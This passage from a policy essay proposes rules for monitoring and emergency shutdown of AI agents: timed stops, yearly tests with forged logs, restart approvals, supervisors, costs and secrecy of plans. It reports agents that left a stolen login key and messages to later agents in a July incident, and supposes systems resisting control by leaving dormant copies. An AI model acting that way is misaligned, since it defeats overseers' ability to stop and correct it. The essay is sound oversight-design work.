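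The yearly test with falsified logs is harder. The testers remove only one agent's network connections from the logs, so the planted violations still produce pages. The developer compares its logs with the network gateway once an hour and discovers the forgery after 60 minutes. Nobody could vouch for any record in that log store during the hour, so all 20,000 agents count as unmonitored, which adds up to 20,000 agent-hours, ten times the limit.

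Comparing the records every minute would help catch this forgery, but a subtler one might still go undetected for hours. The developer will probably fail this test sometimes, and should have to explain each failure to its supervisor. The developer could move its riskiest agents to an environment with no outside connections, where a few hours of undetected forgery would do less damage.

The requirement sets no deadline for restarting the agents, because stopping them within the limits already satisfies it. Before they restart, the monitor must pass its retest, staff must understand the cause, and two people from different teams must approve. If the developer exceeds its tolerance in a real incident, it should phone the supervisor within 24 hours.

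The AI Office is the obvious supervisor for developers that sign the Code. New York's new office might be better suited, since the Department of Financial Services already supervises the cybersecurity of banks and insurers. Neither office currently has a rule like this to enforce.

### Cost, secrecy and scarce expertise

A small company can meet this requirement without round-the-clock staff or a reserve monitor. It can let its agents stop automatically whenever the monitor fails, and look into the cause the next morning. It would lose some working time and might need a few days of engineering to set up the timer. Small developers could struggle with the cost of the other measures. Covering a single role at all hours would take up 14% of the staff of a 30-person company, and a reserve monitor with its own machines and supplier would add to that.

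Lawmakers could also exempt small companies, as California does for part of SB 53. This makes sense while only the largest developers have dangerous models. The Singapore Consensus, a 2026 statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the leading ones (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). A small company could therefore soon run thousands of agents as capable as those of July on a model it downloaded for free. A threshold based on how many agents a company runs and what they can access would cover that company, unlike one based on revenue or training costs.

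A more serious objection to sharing plans with governments is that if one agency held every large developer's shutdown plans, an intruder could read them all by breaking into one place. California gives some protection to a related kind of document, summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models. Its emergency office must restrict these summaries to staff who need to know, and the state exempts them from public records requests. Even so, the agency doesn't need most of the sensitive details. It could hold the general procedure, contact numbers and test results, and inspect alert thresholds and code words at the developer's office.

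Too much secrecy would shield bad plans from scrutiny. Supervisors could publish how many developers met their tolerance and how long the slowest one took to stop its agents, without naming the weakness responsible. Because there are only a handful of large developers, readers might guess which company did badly, but that would embarrass the company without telling an attacker much.

Regulators may also lack the people to judge these plans. Gekker and colleagues point out that few experts know both machine learning and cybersecurity, and AI companies can pay them far more than a government can. Judging the plans is also getting harder because developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and Bengio and colleagues warn that human operators may struggle to understand and verify that oversight.

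Checking a requirement with measured results takes less of this expertise. An official doesn't need to understand how the monitor works to watch a test, read a power meter and note when the last agent stopped. Choosing realistic false data for the yearly test takes specialists, but one team could serve several developers. The supervisor could start with the timed stop and add the test with false data once it has hired or borrowed such a team.

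### Restoring a service or stopping it safely

The strongest reason to be cautious about borrowing these rules is that banks and grid operators are supposed to restore service. A recovery deadline makes sense when customers need money or electricity. For AI agents, a deadline could push staff to restart before they know what went wrong. OpenAI took more than five hours to rebuild its server in early July, so a two-hour deadline would have penalized it for being too slow, even though its mistake was restarting too soon.

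Gruetzemacher argues that responders have to eliminate the threat before they relax containment, because otherwise they recreate the conditions that led to the incident. A threat can also outlast containment if, for example, a system that resists control leaves dormant copies of itself on other machines. An agent that depends on a model on the developer's servers is more likely to leave behind a stolen login key or a message to later agents, and OpenAI found both in July.

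A developer needs short deadlines for stopping its agents and restoring trustworthy monitoring, but should set no deadline for restarting the agents. Monitoring has to come back quickly, even if everything else stays off, because staff need it to find out what the intruder left behind.

If hospitals come to depend on a developer's model, switching it off could injure patients, and fear of that could make the developer's staff hesitate. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that in a national emergency, leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they know society can cope with it. A developer can prepare by separating customers' services from its research agents, so that it can stop one without the other, and by telling customers in advance to plan for working without the model. A hospital that already has paper procedures for computer failures could use them for this too.
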